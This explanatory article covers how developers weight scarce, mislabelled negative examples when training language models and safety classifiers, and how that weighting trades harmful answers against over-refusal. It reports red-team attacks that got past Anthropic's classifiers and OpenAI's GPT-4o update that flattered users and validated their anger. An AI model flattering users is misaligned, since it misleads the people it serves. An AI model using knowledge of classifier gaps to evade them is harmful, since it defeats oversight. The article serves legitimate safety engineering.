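# Learning what a model must avoid from scarce and unevenly weighted negative examples

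## What a negative example is and why there are so few

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is after any stretch of text, and writes by choosing words according to those probabilities. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from these models, partly by showing them examples of good answers. They also use negative examples, which show what the model must avoid, such as instructions for making a poison or a reply that encourages a user's delusion.

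Negative examples are scarce, sometimes mislabelled, and often drawn from different kinds of prompts (user messages) than the good examples. A developer who trains on both together has to choose an example weight for each negative example, a number that multiplies its loss (the measure of error that training reduces). A weight of 10 has the same effect as ten copies of the example. If the weight is too low, the harmful behaviour hardly changes, and if it is too high, the model may start refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

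### How training uses good and bad answers

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional sequence of training. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on prompts paired with suitable answers, which raises the probability of those answers. The last stage uses human judgements of answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar account of ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes the model on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models", then has it write its own answers, rates them, and makes the higher-rated ones more likely and the lower-rated less likely.

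Supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the answers it trains on, so a developer at that stage can do little with a bad answer except leave it out. The last stage of training can also lower an answer's probability, and most negative examples are used there.

That stage also needs a brake. Developers express the judgements as a reward, a number for each pair of prompt and answer, and a model that maximised the reward alone might end up writing ungrammatical text that happens to score well. They therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from which this training starts, the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from it. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $r$ for the reward, $\pi_\theta$ for the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, training maximises the average of

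$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities over the answers the trained model writes, and it is zero when the models agree. The constant β sets how strongly the trained model is penalized for moving away from the other model.

The same ratio, taken for a single answer, gives the implied reward:

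$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with a probability of 2% and training reduces this to 1%. The log of one half is −0.69, so with β at 0.1 the implied reward is −0.069. Answers that become more likely have a positive implied reward. It is called the implied reward because, for the model that maximises the objective above, it equals the true reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt. Developers can therefore train on the implied reward directly, without a separate reward model.

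Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, works this way. Its data are paired preferences: one prompt, two answers, and a judgement that answer $y_w$ is better than answer $y_l$. Its loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two implied rewards widens. Pairs have a convenient property here. Every bad answer arrives with a better answer to the same prompt, so the two kinds are equal in number, and the term that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

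A single label applies to one answer instead of a pair. An acceptance is a prompt and answer that somebody has marked as good, for example with a thumbs-up, and a rejection is one marked as bad, by a thumbs-down or a reviewer's flag. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than pairs, and they designed their training method, KTO, to use them. But the balance between good and bad labels depends on what users and reviewers happen to produce, and a rejection may concern a prompt with no good answer on record. The developer therefore has to choose how much weight to give the bad answers, whereas the form of paired data largely settles it.

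### Three things that go by the same name

A rejection is the most literal kind of negative example. It records a harmful answer that the model wrote or might write, and training on it lowers the probability of that answer. It corrects harmful answers that the model has a real chance of giving, but it doesn't show what the model should have written instead.

A refusal demonstration pairs a harmful prompt with a refusal for the model to imitate. Mechanically, it is a positive example, because training raises the probability of the refusal. It corrects a failure to refuse a certain type of request, and developers can write one before any model has misbehaved. Refusal demonstrations cannot correct over-refusal, and too many of them can cause it. Training on helpful answers to harmless prompts, especially those that resemble harmful ones, corrects over-refusal.

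Refusal is also the wrong response to teach for some harms. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health and rated the safety of answers from several models. In one sample conversation, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model keeps talking, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and points to people who can help. Such a demonstration has the same form as one that teaches refusal, but gives a better response.

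The third kind is a harmful prompt or answer that somebody has labelled to train a separate classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless. These examples help the classifier catch harms it misses, while harmless examples reduce its false alarms. The language model doesn't change and would still write the harmful answer, but the system around it can withhold that answer or, as OpenAI does with some sensitive conversations, pass the exchange to a safer model.

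One logged answer can serve in more than one of these roles. A flagged answer may train the classifier and act as a rejection, and its prompt, paired with a new reply, becomes a refusal demonstration. The weight used in one role does not apply in another, because the possible errors differ.

### Why rejections are rare

Deployed models seldom give harmful answers. The most detailed public figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks of March 2026 and had another model grade one answer in each. Per 100,000 answers, the grader flagged about 110 for disallowed sexual content, 63 for harassment, 16 for helping with violent wrongdoing and 4 for unsafe help with self-harm. The eleven categories of disallowed content add up to about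 311, or 0.3%, though the share of answers with any disallowed content is lower if some fall into several categories. Nine further categories, including made-up facts and false claims to have finished a task, bring the sum to 1.4%. The sample excludes business customers and users who do not share their data, so the rates for all traffic may differ.

The rates also change from one model to the next. Hateful answers went from 11 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38 with GPT-5.1, 18 with GPT-5.2 and 39 with GPT-5.4. A developer therefore cannot simply reuse an earlier release's harm rate, which is the true share of harmful answers in the data.

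Even a large log contains almost no examples of the rarest harms. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations, so one such log in twenty would contain no examples of it.

Users can point out bad answers, but they rarely do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. Of about 36,000 turns, some 200 (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People have little reason to interrupt their work to rate an answer. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, or 0.16%. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), learners of English rated about 3%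 of the automated comments they viewed on their essays, but 92% of the ratings were likes, which leaves roughly one dislike for every 430 comments viewed.

Users also dislike responses for reasons other than harm. In the benchmark that Hong and colleagues built from user feedback, the most common failure was verbosity. Users can also like responses that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average where users had acted on the model's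 advice and voiced regret, so ratings do reflect some of these harms, but only after the user has acted.

OpenAI met a related problem in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals for GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within three days. In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that the combined changes in the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Because several changes were made together, the effect of the ratings can't be isolated, but the case does show that the relative weight of a feedback signal can matter even when the signal is "often useful", as OpenAI described it.

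Developers could instead infer dissatisfaction from users' behaviour, which provides far more signals. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. But a user may rephrase a question for reasons other than dissatisfaction, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports mixed results from training on feedback inferred from chat logs. Using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Silence is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a satisfied user may read a useful answer without copying or liking it. By the same reasoning, leaving a harmful answer unrated doesn't mean that the user approved of it.

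That leaves paid reviewers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names the cost and operational complexity of collection as one of the two main challenges of preference data, and labels cost more when judging the harm takes expertise. More than 170 clinicians supported OpenAI's mental health work, and the psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed just over 1,800 answers. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Even an expert's label is therefore open to dispute in about one case in four, at least in this field.

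Developers can collect more bad answers by choosing prompts that provoke them. Williams and colleagues report that, on real prompts that earlier models had answered badly, 21% of GPT-5.4's answers in the harassment category were unsafe, compared with 0.06% of answers in ordinary use. But the prompts behind rejected answers collected this way are quite unlike everyday ones.

### A running example

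In a hypothetical log of 100,000 answers, 1,000 (1%) are harmful. This rate is within the range that the OpenAI figures suggest for narrower and broader definitions of a bad answer. Reviewers flag 300 of the harmful answers and, by mistake, 100 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 100 | 98,900 | 99,000 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

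The developer sees only the bottom row. The 400 flagged answers serve as rejections. The other 99,600 are unflagged, whether or not they are harmful.

There are 249 unflagged answers for every flagged one. If all examples have the same weight, flagged answers make up 0.4% of the terms in the average loss. A developer can give them more weight, but how much more depends on how many wrongly refused harmless requests the developer judges to be as bad as one harmful answer. That number can't be calculated from the counts in the table. Developers of a homework helper and a laboratory assistant could reasonably choose very different numbers.

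Reviewers also missed 700 harmful answers. The flagging probability, the chance that a harmful answer is flagged, is only 30%, and about one unflagged answer in 142 is harmful. A developer who treats every unflagged answer as accepted will train the model towards 700 harmful answers and away from 300. Positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of statistics, deals with data like this, in which only some members of one class are labeled.

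The flags are also unreliable. Reviewers wrongly flag only one harmless answer in 990, but harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a quarter of all flags are wrong. OpenAI compares detecting rare conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Any weight the developer gives the 400 rejections also applies to the 100 harmless answers among them.

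Finally, the flagged and unflagged answers differ in subject. Of the 400 flagged answers, 240 concern chemistry or medicine, compared with only 4,980 (5%) of the unflagged answers. An answer about chemistry or medicine is therefore about 27 times as likely to be flagged as an answer about anything else (4.6% against 0.17%). The model may misbehave more often on these subjects, or reviewers may look harder at them, and the counts fit both explanations. In either case, training can reduce the loss on the 240 flagged answers by making the model refuse questions about chemistry and medicine in general, including a nurse's question about the maximum safe dose of paracetamol.

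## From the cost of an error to the weight of an example

A system that decides whether to answer a request can err by giving a harmful answer or by refusing a harmless request. The cost ratio is the number of wrongful refusals that the developer considers as bad as one harmful answer. It determines how likely harm must be before the system should refuse. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived this threshold and showed how to build it into the training data by reweighting the examples.

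### The probability at which to refuse

Suppose that the developer in the running example chooses a cost ratio of 50 and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that answering a request would do harm. Answering then has an expected cost of $50p$. Refusing has an expected cost of $1-p$, because a refusal is a mistake only if the answer would have been harmless. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

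$$50p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{51} \approx 2\%.$$

For a cost ratio of $C$, the threshold is $1/(1+C)$. A system using this threshold refuses many requests that are probably harmless. When $C = 50$, 50 of every 51 requests at the threshold are harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

The cost of an error can also differ between examples. A bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of that payment, so the threshold for a large payment should be lower than for a small one. Similarly, a developer might decide that advice to take a dangerous dose is as bad as 500 refusals and that an insult is as bad as two. The thresholds would then be 0.2% and 33%, so a single weight for all harmful examples would be wrong for at least one of the two.

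Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A developer might assign a cost of 1 to a wrongful refusal, because the user loses a useful answer, and also a credit of 1 to every useful answer given. This counts the same answer twice and would raise the threshold from 2% to 2/52, or 3.8%.

### Weights, copies and thresholds

Standard training methods aim for accuracy, which means refusing when harm is more likely than not. Elkan's theorem shows how to change the data so that a threshold of one half gives the same decisions as a different threshold $p^*$ would on the original data. The developer multiplies the number of harmless examples by $p^*/(1-p^*)$. For a threshold of 1/51, this factor is 1/50. Since only the relative weight of the two classes matters, the developer can instead give each harmful example a weight of 50.

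The loss function shows why this works. Take a group of requests that look alike to the classifier, a share $p$ of which are harmful. If the classifier gives them all the score $q$ and harmful examples have a weight of $w$, the average loss is

$$-\,w\,p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

When $w$ is 50, the score exceeds one half exactly when $p$ exceeds 1/51. But the score is no longer the probability of harm. A request with a 1% chance of harm scores 0.34, and one with a 5% chance scores 0.72.

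A developer can delete harmless examples instead of weighting or copying harmful ones. If the developer in the running example knew the true labels, keeping only 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless answers would have the same effect as a weight of 50. Deletion reduces the compute needed for training but discards 97,020 harmless examples, including many that resemble harmful ones and so help prevent over-refusal. The theorem assumes the mix of harmless examples stays the same. If the developer deleted mostly medical questions, the remaining data would overstate the risk of such questions.

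For the classifiers common at the time, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, estimating the probability of harm, and then applying the threshold, rather than using weights or resampling, because changing the class balance had little effect on those classifiers. This also lets a developer change the cost ratio without retraining.

That advice suits a safety classifier, whose score the developer can compare with a threshold. A language model that learns to refuse from examples has no such threshold, so weights are the natural tool for training it. They reproduce the threshold only approximately, however, because the model writes by sampling. If it learned exactly the scores above as its probabilities of refusing, it would refuse a request with a 1% chance of harm about one time in three, while the ideal rule would always answer it.

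### What balancing the classes assumes

Developers often weight a rare class so that it counts as much in total as the common one. With 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless answers, each harmful answer gets a weight of 99, which corresponds to a threshold of 1%. The developer is then treating one harmful answer as being as bad as 99 wrongful refusals, perhaps without noticing, and that number comes entirely from the harm rate. If a better model brought the harm rate down to 0.1%, balancing would treat one harmful answer as being as bad as 999 wrongful refusals, although harmful answers would be no worse than before. Leaving the data unweighted is no more neutral, since it treats the two errors as equally bad.

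The developer in the running example has only flags to work with, and balancing flagged against unflagged answers takes a weight of 249 on each flagged answer. With that weight, a crude classifier that sees only the subject of a request would refuse every question about chemistry or medicine, including the nurse's question about paracetamol. Of the 5,220 answers on those subjects, 240 have a flag, so any weight above 4,980/240, or about 21, has this effect. The weight would have to exceed 591 for the classifier to refuse questions on all other subjects too.

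At a cost ratio of 50, refusing all 5,220 would be the right decision for a classifier this crude, if every flag were correct and no harm went unflagged. It would prevent 240 harmful answers, which count as much as 12,000 wrongful refusals, while causing only 4,980. With a lower weight, the nurse's question would be answered, but so would the harmful ones. Avoiding both errors takes a classifier that can tell the nurse's question from the dangerous ones, and changing the weight can't give it that ability.

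A developer who has already trained on balanced data can correct the scores afterwards using Elkan's second theorem. The adjustment is simplest in terms of odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). For a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the true odds are the reported odds multiplied by the odds of harm in real traffic. At a harm rate of 1%, a reported probability of 50% means a true probability of 1%, and the correct cutoff for a cost ratio of 50 is a reported probability of 66%. At a harm rate of 0.3%, the cutoff rises to 87%. Harm rates change from one model to the next, as OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5 series show, so the developer has to recalculate the cutoff with each release. The correction assumes that only the harm rate differs between the training data and real traffic. If the prompts within each class differ too,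 the developer needs weights that depend on the prompt.

### Fixing one error rate

Few developers could justify choosing a cost ratio of 50 over one of 30. Neyman-Pearson classification doesn't require a cost ratio. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) defines the method's aim as minimising one error rate while keeping the other below a limit the user specifies.

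As *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) explains, ordinary training minimises the sum of the two error rates, each multiplied by how common its class is. In the running example, this is 0.99 times the share of harmless requests refused (the false-refusal rate) plus 0.01 times the share of harmful requests answered (the miss rate). A system that never refuses therefore has an overall error of only 1%. A cost ratio of 50 raises the second coefficient to 0.5. Under the Neyman-Pearson approach, the developer instead limits the false-refusal rate to, say, 0.1% and minimises the miss rate within that limit. Each rate concerns only one class, so the developer doesn't need to know the cost ratio or the harm rate.

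A limit still implies a cost ratio. The best system under a limit also refuses when the probability of harm exceeds some threshold. If that threshold is 10%, the developer is treating one harmful answer as being as bad as nine refusals. Working out this ratio is worthwhile because a limit that sounds strict may imply a ratio that nobody would defend.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, notes that a developer can tune the measured error rate to the limit and still have a substantial chance that the true rate exceeds it. As a remedy, the review describes ranking the scores of held-out examples and picking a threshold far enough along the ranking to keep the true rate under the limit with high probability.

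This takes many examples of the class concerned. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The most cautious choice is a threshold below the lowest score among the held-out harmful examples. If the true miss rate were 1% or more, the chance that all $n$ examples scored above the threshold would be at most $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% only at 299 examples. In the running example, reviewers correctly flagged 300 harmful answers, so setting the threshold would leave only one for training. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the flagged answers were typical of all harmful ones. Limiting false refusals to 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 harmless examples, which are easy to find. Scarcity is thus a practical reason to limit false refusals, even for a developer who cares more about misses.

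The unconstrained error can become large. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates this with data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and proposes letting the classifier leave some cases undecided. A chat service could pass undecided requests to a human reviewer or to a less capable model.

### Where deployed classifiers draw the line

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the successor system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed the Neyman-Pearson pattern in several comparisons. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot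 conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through.

One of these comparisons used about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to extract dangerous information. The best probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activity of the language model it protects, missed about 1.4% of the attacks. In separate trials, paid testers attacked whole systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious vulnerability when a single attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

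| System | Share of production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier reading the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The counts for the three newer systems are too small to rank them, and the questions and rewards for testers changed along the way. But together the newer systems had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old system's rate, while refusing less traffic. A more accurate classifier can reduce both kinds of error, while moving a threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other.

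A limit holds only for the traffic on which the developer set it. The last-generation system refused 0.1% of WildChat but 0.073% of production traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues cite 0.38% for the system that Anthropic described a year earlier. The rate of false alarms also varies widely between subjects. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness. The probe in the later work flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, despite the same overall limit of 0.1%. A chemist may therefore have harmless requests flagged much more often than the overall rate.

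Anthropic gave priority to the other error when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse of biology could be catastrophic. It described these safeguards to customers as "tuned first for robustness". Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's figure that under 5% of sessions included a blocked request. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the rates in the table.

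In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gave no miss rate, so we don't know how many more harmful requests, if any, the new classifier misses.

Anthropic describes the setting as an adjustable "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable in that area. This is consistent with Elkan's rule, under which the threshold should fall if a miss does more damage. Yet the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

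A blocked request to Fable 5 goes to a weaker Claude model, so the user still gets an answer. If sending a harmless request to the weaker model is only a fifth as bad as refusing it, a cost ratio of 50 becomes 250, and the threshold falls from 2% to 0.4%.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

The equivalence between weights and thresholds assumes that the model cannot distinguish some harmful requests from harmless ones, so it must trade one kind of error against the other. A large neural network may be able to classify every training example correctly. The data are then separable for that network, and it can fit each example without misclassifying another, whatever their weights.

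The details depend on the shape of the loss. An example's margin $m$ is the distance of its score from the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side. For large margins, the usual logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying the loss by 50 gives

$$50\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln 50)},$$

so a weight of 50 has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 50$, or 3.9. Once every example is on the correct side, the network can always reduce the loss further by making all its scores more extreme. The margins keep growing, while the reduction stays at 3.9 and matters less and less.

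A small example shows the boundary moving. Put one harmless example at 0 on a line and one harmful example at 1. The classifier's score is $a(x-t)$, where $t$ is the boundary and $a$ is the steepness. Without weights, the best boundary is in the middle, at 0.5. With a weight of 50 on the harmful example, the best boundary for a given steepness is approximately

$$t=\frac12-\frac{\ln 50}{2a}.$$

At a steepness of 10 the boundary is at 0.30, so the classifier treats more of the line as harmful. The boundary moves back to 0.48 at a steepness of 100 and to 0.498 at 1,000. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for reducing the loss step by step, keeps increasing the steepness, so the weight gradually loses its effect.

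Training a linear classifier on separable data ends at the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest examples on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights can't change this boundary, because an example with a weight of 50 is equivalent to 50 copies in the same place, and copies don't alter the gap. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed the effect of weighting formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* and extended the analysis to nonlinear networks, under certain assumptions about separability.

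In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small images of each. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) with nine random starting points. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, they had no clear effect on that number.

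Individual images also tended to get the same label whatever the weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of the random starting points for a given weighting. The first figure uses majority votes over the nine runs, which removes some noise, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, changing the weight seems to have mattered no more than changing the starting point. The weights also had little effect when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

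Deleting examples did have a lasting effect. Networks trained on fewer images of one animal labelled more test images as the other animal, and weights meant to compensate did not restore the balance. Deletion can remove the examples nearest the boundary, whereas copying examples does not change their positions. Weighting and deletion are therefore no longer interchangeable in a network that fits all its data.

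Early stopping and L2 regularisation also preserved some of the weights' influence. Early stopping ends training before the margins have grown large, and L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, which prevents the scores from becoming ever more extreme. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the scores and had no such effect. Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect of a weight now depends on the strength of the penalty or on the stopping time, neither of which has anything to do with the cost of an error.

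Weights still affect what a model learns when its training labels conflict. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe that scores a conversation word by word, but each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with the same words as a harmless one. No probe can satisfy both labels on the shared opening. They therefore gave more weight to the positions that the probe scored as most likely harmful. This reduced the penalty for low scores on the harmless openings of harmful exchanges and heavily penalised high scores on harmless exchanges. Attacks succeeded least often when they combined this weighting with smoothing the scores over neighbouring words, and most often when they used neither.

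### Logit adjustment and other losses

A threshold applied after training can't fade during training. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) develops thresholding into a general method for networks with many classes, some of them rare. A logit is the raw score a network gives a class before converting the scores into probabilities. The method subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit. If 1% of examples are harmful, this raises the harmful class's logit by $\ln 99$, about 4.6, relative to the harmless class's.

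For two classes, this is equivalent to Elkan's threshold. An adjustment of $\ln 99$ puts the threshold at 1%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 99. A developer with a cost ratio of 50 should add $\ln 50$ instead.

Menon and colleagues tested the method on image collections, measuring error as the average of the error rates for each class. In one collection with ten classes, the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest, close to the imbalance in the running example. Adjustment after training reduced the error from 27.2% to 22.6%, and choosing the best size for the adjustment reduced it to 19.1%. On iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals, the error fell from 38.7% to 34.0%.

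Tuning matters because large networks are often overconfident. If a classifier gives nearly every request a logit above 20 or below −20, adding 3.9 changes few decisions. Elkan likewise recommends finding the threshold by experiment for naive Bayes, an older type of classifier that ranks examples well but exaggerates its probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues avoided relying on the classifier's probabilities by setting their threshold on held-out traffic.

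Menon and colleagues also built the adjustment into the loss. With two classes and a harm rate of 1%, the loss for a harmful example changes from $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to

$$\log(1+99\,e^{-m}).$$

This version did slightly better than adjustment after training with its standard setting, with errors of 22.3% on the ten classes and 33.6% on iNaturalist. Menon and colleagues present it as a remedy for the weakness of ordinary weights on separable data, because it requires a larger margin for rare classes. But Wang and colleagues argue that such additive corrections are as ineffective as weights without regularisation or early stopping. The formula supports this claim for very long training, since at large margins $\log(1+99e^{-m})$ and the weighted loss $99\log(1+e^{-m})$ both approach $99e^{-m}$. At smaller margins the two losses differ, so the adjustment can still help in training of ordinary length.

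*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment also assumes the examples of each class look the same in training and in use, but a handful of examples may not represent a rare class well. If most of the known harmful answers concern chemistry, correcting for frequency will not teach the classifier to recognise other harms.

Wang and colleagues propose replacing the exponentially decaying loss with one that decays like $1/m$ at large margins $m$. Doubling every margin then halves every term, so the weights keep their relative importance however long training lasts. In the example with two points on a line, a weight of 50 now puts the best boundary at 0.12 whatever the steepness.

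Wang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 cat images and 500 dog images, keeping 80% for training, and on a small set of celebrity portraits. In the main comparison, the networks trained until they had fitted every training example. With weights, the new loss was more accurate than the standard one on both collections, by up to 9 percentage points. Stopping some weighted runs early, before the networks had fitted all the data, improved the accuracy of both losses. Simply discarding examples from the common class was also highly competitive.

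Under this loss, however, the cost ratio is no longer the right weight. In the setting Wang and colleagues analysed, where the test data contain equal numbers of both classes, good performance required a weight close to the cube of the imbalance, or about 970,000 for an imbalance of 99. Their experiments used smaller exponents, 1.5 and 2, which were the largest that kept training stable. A developer who adopts such a loss would have to find the weight by trial.

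### Does this apply to short fine-tuning?

Language models are large enough to memorise a few hundred rejections, but developers usually fine-tune them for only a few epochs. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs judged equivalent took over 100 epochs to settle, but developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four. At that length, weights should still have a considerable effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also treats training with a finite number of steps as a case where weights can matter.

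Copying examples uses up that margin of safety in fewer epochs. With 50 copies of each rejection, a model trains on every rejection 150 times in three epochs, but on every harmless example only three times. It may memorise the rejections long before it has learned much from the harmless examples.

A KL penalty should also help weights keep their influence, by preventing the extreme scores that make it fade. For the objective in the first section, the best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, β is 1, and all other answers have a reward of zero. A reward of −1 for the harmful answer reduces its probability to 0.75%, and a reward of −2 reduces it to 0.28%. More training would not erase that difference, because the objective's optimum depends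 on the size of the negative reward. This argument is purely mathematical, and neither Byrd and Lipton nor Wang and colleagues tested a KL penalty.

DPO offers less protection because its loss contains no separate KL penalty. If the model can widen the gap between the two implied rewards for every pair, the loss keeps falling without reaching a minimum, as it does for a classifier on separable data. The constant β only rescales the gap. Weighting certain pairs would therefore affect a short training run, but the effect could fade in a long one. KTO, which has its own rule for weighting acceptances and rejections, needs separate treatment because its loss has a different shape.

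A developer can't assume that a weight of 50 produces a threshold of 2%, because the same weight can have a strong effect after one epoch and a weaker one after twenty. The cost ratio is more useful for choosing between finished models. The developer can train several versions with different weights and stopping times, then count each version's harmful answers and wrongful refusals on held-out requests. Multiplying the harmful answers by 50 and adding the wrongful refusals gives each version a total, and the developer keeps the version with the lowest one. If harmful requests make up a larger share of the held-out set than of real traffic, the developer must first scale both counts to match that traffic.

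## What happens when training pushes a bad answer down

A classifier that sorts requests into harmful and harmless has two possible outputs, so lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other. A language model chooses among a vast number of answers. An accepted answer shows the model which answer should become more likely, but a rejected answer doesn't show which others should gain the probability it loses.

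### Where the probability goes

Suppose a user asks about paracetamol doses and the model has three possible answers. It refuses with probability 0.5, gives safe help with probability 0.3, and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.2. The model computes these probabilities using softmax, which divides the exponential of each answer's logit by the sum of all three exponentials.

Training on the rejection lowers the log-probability of the harmful answer. The derivative of that log-probability is $1-0.2=0.8$ with respect to the harmful answer's own logit, −0.5 with respect to the refusal logit and −0.3 with respect to the safe-help logit. A gradient step of size 1 against the harmful answer therefore lowers its logit by 0.8 and raises the logits of refusal and safe help by 0.5 and 0.3. The probability of refusal rises from 0.5 to 0.625, that of safe help rises from 0.3 to 0.307, and that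 of the harmful answer falls from 0.2 to 0.068.

The harmful answer's probability fell by 0.132, and 95% of that went to refusal, which was already the most likely answer. The training step multiplies each remaining answer's current probability π by $e^{\pi}$ before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The most likely answer therefore grows by the largest factor, and repeating the step makes the imbalance worse.

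| Steps | Refusal | Safe help | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.307 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.259 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.814 | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.948 | 0.052 | 0.0001 |

After five steps, the harmful answer has almost disappeared, but so has most of the safe help. The model now over-refuses, although no example in the data favored refusal. A high example weight does the same damage in fewer steps. With a learning rate of 0.02, a weight of 50 produces one step of size 1.

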